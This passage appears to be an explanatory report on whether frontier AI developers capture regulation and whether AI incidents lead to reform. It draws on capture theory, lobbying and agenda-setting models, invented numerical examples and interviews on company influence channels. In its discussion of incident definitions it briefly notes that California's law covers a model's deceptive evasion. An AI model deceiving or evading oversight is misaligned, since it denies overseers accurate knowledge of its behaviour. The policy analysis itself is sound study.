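# Regulatory capture by frontier AI developers, and whether incidents lead to reform

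## What regulatory capture is, and how an incident might end it

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Economists, historians and political scientists have studied it for about seventy years, in railways, broadcasting, banking and medicines. The companies that train the most capable AI systems are now suspected of regulatory capture too, because they lobby on the rules that would bind them and know more about their technology than governments do. Separate research on disasters bears on whether accidents and scandals can end capture.

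Suppose a legislature considers a bill that would require AI developers to submit to safety checks. The companies oppose it, and it fails. A year later an AI system causes serious harm, and a legislator reintroduces the bill. The questions are whether it passes this time and, if it does, whether the companies behave any differently five years later.

California is a partial example. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a less strict successor, SB 53, in September 2025. A bill can return and pass in a softer form, so the passage of a second bill does not by itself show that anyone's influence has weakened.

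### The test for capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call a policy outcome regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about by influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism.

Three invented cases fall outside this test:

- A draft law requires developers to report every wrong answer their models give. Company engineers explain to the committee that the regulator would drown in reports, and the committee narrows the duty to events that endanger life. Industry has changed the rule, and improved it.
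- A legislature writes an audit law in a hurry, with no company in the room, and a drafting slip exempts half the models it meant to cover. The rule is bad, but no lobbyist had a hand in it.
- Companies campaign hard against a duty to publish safety plans, and the legislature enacts a sound version anyway. The companies sought influence and did not get their way.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply a stricter standard. They count a policy shift as capture only if the industry deliberately pushed policy away from the public interest and the shift is consistent or repeated. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest is, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, and show that deliberate industry action was strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Showing that companies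 had a motive or that they gained is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are the more common error.

In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and scholars long treated the refusal as a classic case of a regulator favouring existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that they found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters in a closer look at the record. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

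Capture also varies in degree, which Moss and Carpenter express algebraically. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the benefit that capture destroys (or the cost it adds), and η the minimum net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below η, and weak when it does not. Suppose η is zero, the benefits are 10 and the costs 4. Industry influence can then destroy up to 6 of the benefits before the public would be better off with no rule. A safety law that lost its audit clause to lobbying may be captured and still worth keeping. The algebra suits existing rules, however. If lobbying blocks a worthwhile rule altogether, the public loses all of *B* − *K*.

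### Two directions of capture

The older theory of capture concerns companies that want regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run for the industry's own benefit. An expensive licence, for example, protects firms that already hold one by keeping rivals out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. Dickinson applies the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that laws written in fear of a new technology entrench the incumbents, because the largest technology companies are well placed to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rely mostly on general law on fraud, contract and injury instead.

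Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weaker than the public interest calls for, to prevent their enforcement, or to stop them from passing. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. They see a plausible instance in American banking, where two federal regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and thrifts they supervised. In 2014 they judged that pressure to reduce regulation was "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it. That judgement is about industry in general and does not settle which kind of pressure AI companies apply.

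The effect of an accident depends on the direction of capture. A serious accident works against companies that have been holding back a safety rule, but it gives companies seeking a licensing regime that only they can afford their best argument for it. A strict new law after an incident would therefore be evidence against corrosive capture, but to tell whether it created entry barriers, somebody would have to check who can afford to comply.

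### Whose public interest

The first condition of the test is the harder one to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for regulation, among them harm prevention, innovation and privacy. Carpenter and Moss describe two standards, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, and decline to choose between them. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This third standard works well for judging an agency that neglects the law it administers, but it helps much less when the dispute is over whether Congress should pass a law at all.

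Preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws, shows how deep the disagreement goes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the White House's plan for a single national standard "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether readers see preemption as capture or as good policy that companies helped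 to win may depend on whether they put protection or growth first.

Carpenter and Moss think the concept is still useful despite this problem. They ask for a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could defeat it. An example is "Developers should tell the authorities about dangerous failures before people are hurt." A researcher can then compare a reporting clause before and after lobbying to see whether the final text serves that purpose less well. Someone who rejects the purpose can at least see where they disagree.

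### The companies and the rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws need a more precise definition. California's SB 53 covers developers that "trained or initiated the training" of models using very large amounts of computing power, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 singled out companies that have trained such a model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

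The disputes turn on a handful of rules:

- Published safety plans: SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, carry out and post online a framework for the safety of their models, as the bill's digest on CalMatters sets out.
- Incident reports: under the same law a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).
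- Outside audits: from January 2028 Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent party each year to check their compliance, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind.
- Power to halt a release: a public authority could stop a company from putting a model into use until the company had dealt with a danger.
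- Preemption: a federal law could displace all state rules on a subject, or it could set a floor, in which case only the weaker state rules would give way.

One bill can combine several of these. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require plans, incident reports and independent review. The introduced text would also bar states from adding their own obligations in those areas. A company's endorsement of such a bill does not by itself show whether the company wants the duties, the limit on the states, or both.

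### Focusing events, policy windows and blocking coalitions

An incident is an event that became public in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Legal definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* separates definitions that require actual harm, such as those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, from broader ones that include events that could have caused it. An earlier version of New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, tied its definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The final text follows California's definition, which also covers some events that raise the risk of harm without causing any, such as a model's deceptive evasion. Under the narrower definitions, a developer could keep a near miss secret, which would prevent it from changing anyone's vote.

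Few incidents are focusing events. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced that term in 1984 for a crisis or symbol that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda, a usage that Thomas Birkland (2018) considers too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's narrower definition, which covers sudden, relatively rare events that harm a particular place or community, or reveal the possibility of such harm, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. An AI system that shut down a hospital network overnight would qualify, but a chatbot that gave slightly bad medical advice to millions of people over three years would not, whatever the total damage.

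Kingdon's theory also explains why a shocking event may not lead to reform. He described three streams that mostly develop separately: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists have ready, and politics, which includes the party balance, interest-group preferences and the national mood. A policy window is the limited period when the three come together and a law can pass. Here the accident supplies the problem and the failed bill is the ready proposal, but the politics remain uncertain.

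Reformers face a blocking coalition, meaning the companies, donors, officials and legislators who together can stop or weaken a rule. The coalition does not need a majority, because American lawmaking has many veto points, stages at which one actor can stop a bill, such as a committee, a Senate filibuster or a governor's signature. A bill must get past all of them, so its opponents need to hold only one. Even if an incident wins over a hundred legislators, the bill stays blocked while the decisive committee chair still opposes it.

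### Four links from an incident to a lasting reform

For an accident to end capture, it must draw attention, the attention must change the coalition, the changed coalition must enact a rule, and the rule must last. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all four happening would be about one in four. Evidence that accidents lead to one of these steps is therefore weak evidence that they end capture.

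*From incident to attention.* Birkland's (1998) *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many disasters bring a burst of coverage without the mobilisation that would lead a government to consider acting. They also found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press, although it fits the definition of a focusing event badly, so an event does not have to be sudden to draw attention.

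*From attention to a changed coalition.* Birkland found that after an event, some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. Those trying to contain it benefit if the public sees an accident as unforeseeable, because, as DeLeo and colleagues note, the blame then shifts from people to chance. In bitter disputes, each side may also flood the debate with its own account of the problem, which is one reason why school shootings in the United States get so much attention but seldom change policy. Public concern doesn't necessarily change a coalition. Hendrix cites a survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Saxena reports that by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared a House committee that summer had reached the floor. People can hold an opinion for years without voting on it. An incident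 might add salience, the degree to which voters and politicians attend to the issue at a given time. The signs of a changed coalition are more specific: a legislator switches sides, a donor stops giving, or a company breaks with the others.

*From a changed coalition to an enacted rule.* DeLeo and colleagues recount an encouraging precedent, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They also cite research in which single events tended not to create openings for policy change, while an accumulation of similar experiences did. By that reasoning, a third or fourth AI incident might achieve what the first did not. Opponents who can no longer stop a bill may still be able to weaken it, so one has to compare the enacted text with the bill that failed.

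A reform lasts if the rule is enacted, enforced and still in force after attention has faded. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned from the disaster, since many such laws just give existing programmes more money. Enforcement can also rise and fall with public interest. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety in which political leadership and the prominence of the issue together shaped how the agency enforced its rules.

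The classic statement of the danger is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advising a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected and does not prove that the commission behaved that way. Proof would have to come from years of the commission's own decisions. The new AI laws also have to be judged by how regulators apply them over years. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so it is too early to call that law a lasting reform or a nominal one.

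## What theories of lobbying and crisis predict

A handful of AI companies may get the regulation they want even though the public has far more votes. Economists explain how this can happen by comparing how much each person on either side has at stake with the money and effort each side needs to act. Political scientists have studied how an industry loses this kind of influence, often after a crisis, and some economists have asked why policy can stay the same after one.

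### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act together to pursue it. Everyone who would benefit from a safety law benefits whether or not they helped to pass it, so a self-interested person leaves the letters and donations to others, which economists call free riding. Olson argued that this happens even when the whole group agrees on the goal and how to reach it. A large group acts only if somebody forces its members to contribute, as a union with compulsory membership does, or rewards them separately for taking part.

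In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify acting alone. Suppose a $10 million campaign lowers the chance of a rule passing by 20 percentage points, and the rule would cost each of five developers $200 million. The campaign is worth $40 million to each developer, so any one of them could pay for all of it and still profit. Suppose also that a household expects to gain $50 from the rule. If influence rises in proportion to spending, a $10 donation in favour of the rule raises its chance of passing by 0.00002 percentage points, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to the household.

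Olson expected even small groups to contribute less than would be best for the group, with the largest members bearing more than their share of the cost. By this reasoning, the biggest AI developer would pay for lobbying that also benefits its rivals. Olson built the theory for groups with economic aims and thought it of little use for studying charities and religious bodies. Part of the opposition to developers therefore lies outside his theory, and a safety organisation funded by a few committed donors doesn't refute it.

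Six years later, Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, brought in politicians. His argument runs in four steps:

1. A political decision binds everybody, so everybody has to take part in it, and at the same time. Voting on each issue separately would cost far too much. Voters instead elect representatives and leave them wide discretion.
2. It takes time to learn about a particular rule, and a single vote will hardly ever decide its fate. A voter with little at stake stays ignorant.
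3. Parties need votes and resources all year round. An industry can supply campaign money, fundraisers and party workers, and it can pay for programmes that rally supporters and scatter opponents. ProMarket (2021) adds jobs for politicians who have left office.
4. A representative who turns away ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody more obliging. The public that was spared the cost hardly notices, so its gratitude does not make up for the loss.

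Stigler concluded that politics acts on most strong preferences and ignores weak ones, even those of a majority. He also thought that a compact opponent can stop a larger industry, and that very small industries cannot afford the political process at all. For example, he expected a small occupation to struggle to get a licensing law if a few employers in one industry would have to pay the resulting higher wages. By this reasoning, AI developers would have more to fear from another concentrated industry, such as insurers facing large claims for AI accidents, than from the public.

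### Why the industry does not get everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into algebra and reached a less absolute result. His politician wants the largest possible majority, *M*:

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of potential voters, *n* the number who benefit from a policy, *f* the probability that a beneficiary supports the politician, and *h* the probability that anyone else opposes the politician. Support, *f*, rises with the gain per beneficiary after the costs of lobbying and organising. If a politician spreads a fixed gain over more people, there are more possible supporters, but each has less reason to support the politician. Opposition, *h*, rises with the loss per person and falls when the beneficiaries spend money on persuasion. If people barely notice a small loss, *h* stays low, and the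 politician does best by taking a little from each of many people to give a lot to a few.

In Peltzman's model, each further favour to an industry wins a politician less support than the last and provokes more opposition. The politician stops granting favours when the added opposition would outweigh the added support, which always happens before the industry has everything it could use.

In a hypothetical case, developers ask a committee to strike three clauses from a safety bill. Striking the first would gain the committee's members 10 units of political support and lose them 2. The figures are 6 and 5 for the second clause, and 3 and 9 for the third. The members strike the first two, where they gain more than they lose, and keep the third. If an incident then raises the loss from striking the second clause from 5 to 8, they strike only the first. On this account, an incident shifts the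 terms of a compromise, but neither side gets everything it wants.

Peltzman also expected regulation to lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in expansions, because politicians divide both losses and gains between the two groups. When demand for a product grows, some of the gains go to consumers. He noted that new regulation had often reached industries while they were growing fast, including electricity and telephones early in the twentieth century and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s. By that logic, an AI boom is a better time to pass a safety law than a slump, whether or not an incident has occurred.

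Stigler's strongest claim, that industry acquires its regulation "as a rule", has held up poorly. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, industries that entry controls had protected from new competitors. It also adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. They add that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from agency officials, that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing it, and that some officials care about their agency's mission. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits him with opening regulation to political analysis but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it is meant to fix. The weaker claim that concentrated interests start with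 an advantage, whose size varies from case to case, survives these criticisms.

### What the regulator does not know

Companies can also influence regulation without spending money, because they know things that the government does not. Suppose a regulator will require a safety test only if it costs a developer less than $50 million. The true cost is $20 million, but the developer claims it is $60 million. An honest regulator who cannot check the claim drops the test, which saves the developer $20 million.

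Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled what happens when officials may have reasons to hide evidence. Their model includes Congress, an agency and a firm. The agency sometimes learns the firm's true costs and can then report or hide the evidence, but it cannot fabricate any. The firm will reward the agency for silence up to the value of that silence to the firm, which is $20 million in the hypothetical example. The prospect of a well-paid job may be enough, without a bribe.

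Laffont and Tirole found that the best protection is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. If the government paid three quarters of the cost of the test, the developer would save only $5 million by exaggerating, and the official's silence would be worth less. But a developer who bears only a quarter of the cost has less reason to keep it down. Economists call this kind of cost-sharing a low-powered incentive scheme.

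Laffont and Tirole also find that the group willing to pay the most does not necessarily capture the regulator, as it would if politics were an auction. A group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, and they measure that inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. A developer that gains from Congress's ignorance is well placed because an agency can help it by withholding information, whereas an agency that has found no evidence cannot supply any to a consumer group that needs it.

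If this model describes AI policy, incidents matter mainly through the information they make public. An investigation that published a company's internal test results would reduce the company's advantage even if few voters read them, but a frightening event would not if Congress learned nothing new from it about costs and dangers.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business influence over policy depends mainly on how much attention the public pays. He compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers care a great deal about these rules because a hostile takeover threatens their jobs, but the rules are technical and voters seldom think about them. In such cases, politicians defer to managers' expertise and leave the details to small working groups in which business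 is well represented. Journalists who know little about the subject also tend to adopt the managers' way of describing it.

Culpepper used executive pay as a contrasting case because it angers voters. Once an issue has high salience, politicians can gain votes by defying business, and expertise and private access matter less. He therefore expected the same companies, with the same money and lobbyists, to do well on low-salience issues but worse on high-salience ones.

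His argument also suggests that companies might regain influence after a safety law passes. A legislature may pass the law while the public is paying attention but leave an agency to decide later what counts as an adequate audit, and by then public attention has usually faded.

### An invented rule before and after an incident

The following example, with invented figures, combines stakes and attention. A safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in total, and would be worth $50 to each of 130 million households, or $6.5 billion in total. The rule would leave the country $5.5 billion better off. In this example, everyone who acts puts in effort worth their full stake, and a dollar's worth of effort has the same influence for or against the rule.

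In ordinary times, 2% of households act. These 2.6 million households muster $50 each, or $130 million in total, which is less than a single developer could muster and compares with $1 billion for all the developers together. An incident then raises the share of households that act to 32%, and they muster $2.08 billion, about twice the developers' total. Households match the developers when a little over 15% of them act.

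The advantage does not last. If the households' effort halves every three months, it equals the developers' effort after *t* months, where

2.08 × 2^(−*t*/3) = 1, so *t* = 3 × log₂ 2.08 ≈ 3.2.

After six months the households muster $520 million, and after a year they are back at $130 million. A committee chair who opposes the rule doesn't have to say so in public, because a four-month delay is enough to outlast the households' advantage. If the incident had stirred 64% of households, the advantage would have lasted about 6.2 months. It would have lasted about as long, 6.3 months, with the original 32% if the decline had slowed to a halving every six months.

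Some of the assumptions favour the developers, since five companies may fail to coordinate and 41.6 million households have votes as well as money. Others favour the households, since few people who care about a rule would spend their entire $50 on it and the developers would probably raise their own effort in response. The calculation also assumes that the side that spends more wins, which Laffont and Tirole dispute.

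### How reform gets through

When the window for reform lasts only a few months, reformers have little time to draft a bill from scratch. John Kingdon's theory of three streams (problems, proposals and politics) gives a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. They may spend years getting specialists and legislators used to an idea before a window opens. The window can close because the public thinks the government has dealt with the problem, because a first attempt fails and nobody wants to try again, or because key officials leave. Kingdon also noted that an election can open a window without an accident. His theory suggests that a law passed after an AI incident will closely resemble a bill already written, even if that bill fits the incident poorly.

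Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), described policy as stable for long periods and then changing in short bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the stable periods, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls the subject, protected by a favourable public image, in what they called a policy monopoly. The monopoly breaks when critics change that image and take the dispute to a different venue, such as another committee, a court or a state government. Each success then attracts more critics, so change speeds up.

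Civilian nuclear power in the United States was one of their main cases. In the 1950s, a few federal officials, one congressional committee and the industry controlled policy, and the technology had an image as a source of clean, abundant energy. Critics later challenged this group through the courts, the states and other committees, and it had lost much of its power before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The case suggests that an incident may end the control of a coalition that is already weakening but have much less effect on one that is intact.

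Bursts of change can also go too far. Dickinson describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press through comic books and video games to AI. He adds that agencies find it hard to update technology rules because rulemaking has become slow and legally risky. He worries that laws will outlast the fear that prompted them, while reformers worry that fear will fade before a law passes. Both can happen, since the procedures that slow a new rule also slow its repeal.

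The framework that Paul Sabatier introduced in 1988 and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith emphasizes beliefs. In it, each policy field contains a few advocacy coalitions, which may include legislators, officials, researchers and journalists as well as lobbyists. Members share basic convictions about the problem, such as whether AI is mainly a danger that government should control or mainly an opportunity it should leave alone. They compromise on details fairly easily but rarely change these convictions, so Sabatier recommended studying a field for a decade or more. An outside shock can change a basic policy by shifting votes and resources from one coalition to another, but this is not automatic, because each coalition interprets the shock to suit its beliefs. Opponents of regulation might read an AI accident as evidence that one company was careless.

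Birkland likewise concluded that an event's effect on the agenda depends on both the kind of event and how the groups in the field are organised. An incident in a field with established safety groups could therefore affect the agenda more than a worse incident in a field where nobody is ready to take it up.

### Why a crisis may still leave reform stuck

Everyone may agree that something has to change and still prefer to wait. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, 1991) models this for governments that let deficits and debt grow although delay makes the problem worse. Two groups each want the other to bear more of the cost of fixing the problem. Neither knows how much delay the other can stand, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

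Suppose AI developers and the companies that build products on their models agree on the need for a $100 million audit system but not on how to split the cost. The side that gives in first pays $70 million and the other pays $30 million, so outlasting the other side saves $40 million. If each month of delay costs a side $5 million in lost customers, it gains by waiting another month only if it thinks the chance that the other side will give in during that month is above 12.5%. If an incident raises the cost of delay to $12 million a month, that threshold rises to 30%, so the two sides should settle sooner.

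Who suffers from the delay matters more here than the size of the crisis. A scandal that embarrasses legislators but costs the two industries nothing would not push either of them to settle sooner. An incident that makes the audit system more expensive may prolong the dispute, because the winner would save more. Splitting the cost equally would end the dispute at once, since neither side could gain by waiting.

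Reform can also fail because people do not know whether they will be among the winners. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that a majority may reject a reform that would benefit a majority. Imagine a trade association of 100 small AI firms that votes on whether to back a safety law. The law would bring 60 firms $3 million each, because customers would trust their products more, and cost the other 40 firms $2 million each. Only 45 of the winners know that they will gain. The remaining 55 firms know only that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose about $640,000. They defeat the law by 55 to 45, although the firms together would have gained $100 million.

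If the government imposed the law anyway, 60 firms would discover that they were better off and would vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo, because a harmful reform that passes by mistake can be repealed once the losers know who they are, but if a useful one is rejected, firms never learn who would have gained. One state's law could show other states the effects of a reform, and a temporary federal rule could also reveal them. An incident helps reform if it shows firms which of them would benefit, but it may hinder reform if it makes the future look less predictable.

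Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters*, consider a government that a disaster has left short of money. Their subject is climate policy. A government that wants re-election divides its resources between rebuilding and mitigation, meaning measures that reduce future risk. A disaster makes voters more afraid of the next one, which increases the demand for mitigation (the signal channel). It also destroys output and creates repair bills, which makes mitigation harder to afford (the output channel). In the simplest version of the model, mitigation rises after a disaster if the following expression is positive and falls if it is negative:

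*βακθψ* − *γδK*₀

The first term contains the weight that politicians give to the future (*β*), the effectiveness of mitigation (*α*), the link between climate risk and the chance of a disaster (*κ*), voters' tendency to overreact to recent events (*θ*) and the extra future risk that a disaster brings (*ψ*). The second contains the severity of the damage (*δ*), the capital exposed to it (*K*₀) and a measure of how much more each dollar matters as people grow poorer (*γ*). In an invented example where the first term is 6 and the second is twice the severity, the first minus the second is +4 for a disaster of severity 1 and −2 for one of severity 4.

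Galanis and colleagues conclude that the worst disasters, which alarm the public most, can be the least likely to produce mitigation. This reverses the usual expectation about focusing events, but it depends partly on how they built the model. In the simple version, severity raises the cost of acting but does not affect alarm. In the general version, severity raises both, and the result holds only if the cost outweighs the alarm. Their example, the European windstorms of 1990, fits the prediction, but they say it is not a definitive causal test.

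The output channel would be weak after most AI incidents, since a data leak or a near miss destroys no bridges or factories. Galanis and colleagues also discuss, but do not model, a version in which the scarce resource is attention. A government in a crisis concentrates on immediate repairs and has little capacity left for long-term legislation. If an AI system disabled a power grid, for example, the officials who would draft a safety rule might spend the following months restoring services. Galanis and colleagues recommend setting aside money for mitigation before a disaster. The AI equivalent would be an agency with its own staff and budget for writing rules, which could not be diverted to an emergency.

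### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Several of these theories are consistent with a law either passing or failing after an incident, so the outcome alone is not enough to tell them apart. When a bill stalls, the record of who opposed it and when is more informative.

| Explanation for the stall | What the record should show | What should break it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated stakes (Olson, Stigler) | Legislators side with the developers even while voters are paying attention | Another organised industry with a large stake in the rule |
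| Hidden information (Laffont and Tirole) | Officials drop duties on the strength of company claims that they cannot check | Published evidence, with or without public anger |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | The bill advances while coverage is heavy and loses clauses when it fades | Attention that lasts through the technical stages |
| War of attrition (Alesina and Drazen) | All sides say they want a law and argue over who pays | Rising costs of delay for a side that is holding out, or an even split |
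| Uncertain winners (Fernandez and Rodrik) | Firms that would probably gain oppose the bill or stay neutral | A trial that shows who gains |
| Crowding out (Galanis and colleagues) | Money and staff go to repairs while public concern stays high | Funds and staff reserved in advance |

Stigler's and Culpepper's theories differ most clearly in what they predict when companies lobby on two rules at once, one widely covered in the news and one in a technical annex. If stakes and spending decide the outcome, as Stigler argues, the companies should do about equally well on both rules when the sums involved are similar. If public attention decides it, as Culpepper argues, they should do worse on the publicized rule than on the technical one. Comparing the two rules is more informative than studying one bill before and after an incident, because an incident changes attention, spending and the available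 evidence at once.

If a law passes, its drafts and the votes on it help show which theory fits. Kingdon's theory fits if the text existed before the incident and the law passed within months. Baumgartner and Jones's account also predicts a change of venue, with a new committee or agency taking over the subject and more laws following. Sabatier would expect few people to have changed their views, and the law to have passed because an election or a shift of resources strengthened one coalition. Peltzman's model implies a text somewhere between what the developers wanted and what the original sponsors proposed.

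Near misses can help test Galanis and colleagues' argument against the usual view of focusing events, because they can frighten people without causing damage that has to be repaired. If near misses lead to more safety legislation than destructive accidents with similar coverage, the cost of recovery is probably holding reform back. If destructive accidents lead to more, alarm outweighs that cost, at least at the levels of damage AI systems have caused.

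## Interviews, press coverage and public comments: how AI companies influence policy

Stigler expected companies to win politicians over with votes and money, and Laffont and Tirole expected them to profit from what the government does not know. Three groups of researchers have studied how AI companies try to influence policy in practice. One interviewed policy experts, another coded news articles, and the third analysed comments that organisations and individuals send to US federal agencies.

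### Interviews in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews do not include the companies' own account.

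The interviewer showed the experts a table of channels through which an industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI and whether any were missing. The final list has 15 channels. Nine appear below, with the number of interviews in which experts called each one important.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell policymakers that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China |
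| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet legislators in private or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | A company funds a university laboratory and so shapes what it studies |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials adopt the views of a technology executive they would like to be close to |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |
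| Donations and gifts | 4 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who share its views on regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies may be stalling the work of bodies that write technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies sent comments on a federal framework for managing AI risks |

The numbers measure how many experts shared a view, not how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The interviewer's table may also have prompted some of the answers.

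Agenda-setting means influencing which problems, goals and facts policymakers consider. Besides the race with China, the experts described two less obvious forms. Companies publish their own safety commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and legislators may then treat these as the starting point for a law. Companies also like to argue about technical details, because they have more data than anyone else involved. The former staffer compared debating them to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation and technical discussion can be beneficial.

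Advocacy is direct contact with policymakers. One expert said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. Trade associations can be especially effective because they make a position look like the consensus of a whole industry. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Academic capture can happen without anyone changing their mind because, as the former staffer pointed out, companies can support researchers who already agree with them. Researchers who study large models also need computing power that universities lack, and this dependence favours projects useful to the companies that provide it.

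The other six channels are:

- Revolving door: officials take jobs in the industry, or industry staff move into government. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. The experts disagreed about how much this channel mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.
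- Relationship networks: one expert thought that a major AI company had more say in policy debates partly because one of its executives was so sociable and knew so many people.
- Group identity: lobbyists appeal to party loyalty, and in Europe to the wish to see local AI companies succeed.
- Capture of private regulators: companies influence the auditors and standards bodies that are supposed to check them. Auditors, for example, speak at the same events as the companies they assess.
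- Public relations: a trade association ran an advertising campaign about the benefits of AI.
- Private threats: a regulator might drop an investigation for fear of a lawsuit. Wei and colleagues considered this channel less relevant to the United States and did not pursue it.

Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues agree that it would have been premature to call it captured while the debate was still going on.

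The interviews reflect conditions in early 2024, when no authority in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The experts said relatively little about capture of enforcement. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier safety laws later, so the interviews cannot show how companies behave towards a regulator that already has power over them.

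Most experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them thought AI developers were not yet trying to shut out rivals because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that may no longer apply. Another said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

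Wei and colleagues match their remedies to the channels:

- Against agenda-setting and information management, they suggest giving other groups a say before officials write the first draft, and requiring companies to report information that the government can verify. Governments and civil society would also need technical experts of their own.
- Against academic capture, they suggest research funding and computing power that do not come from industry.
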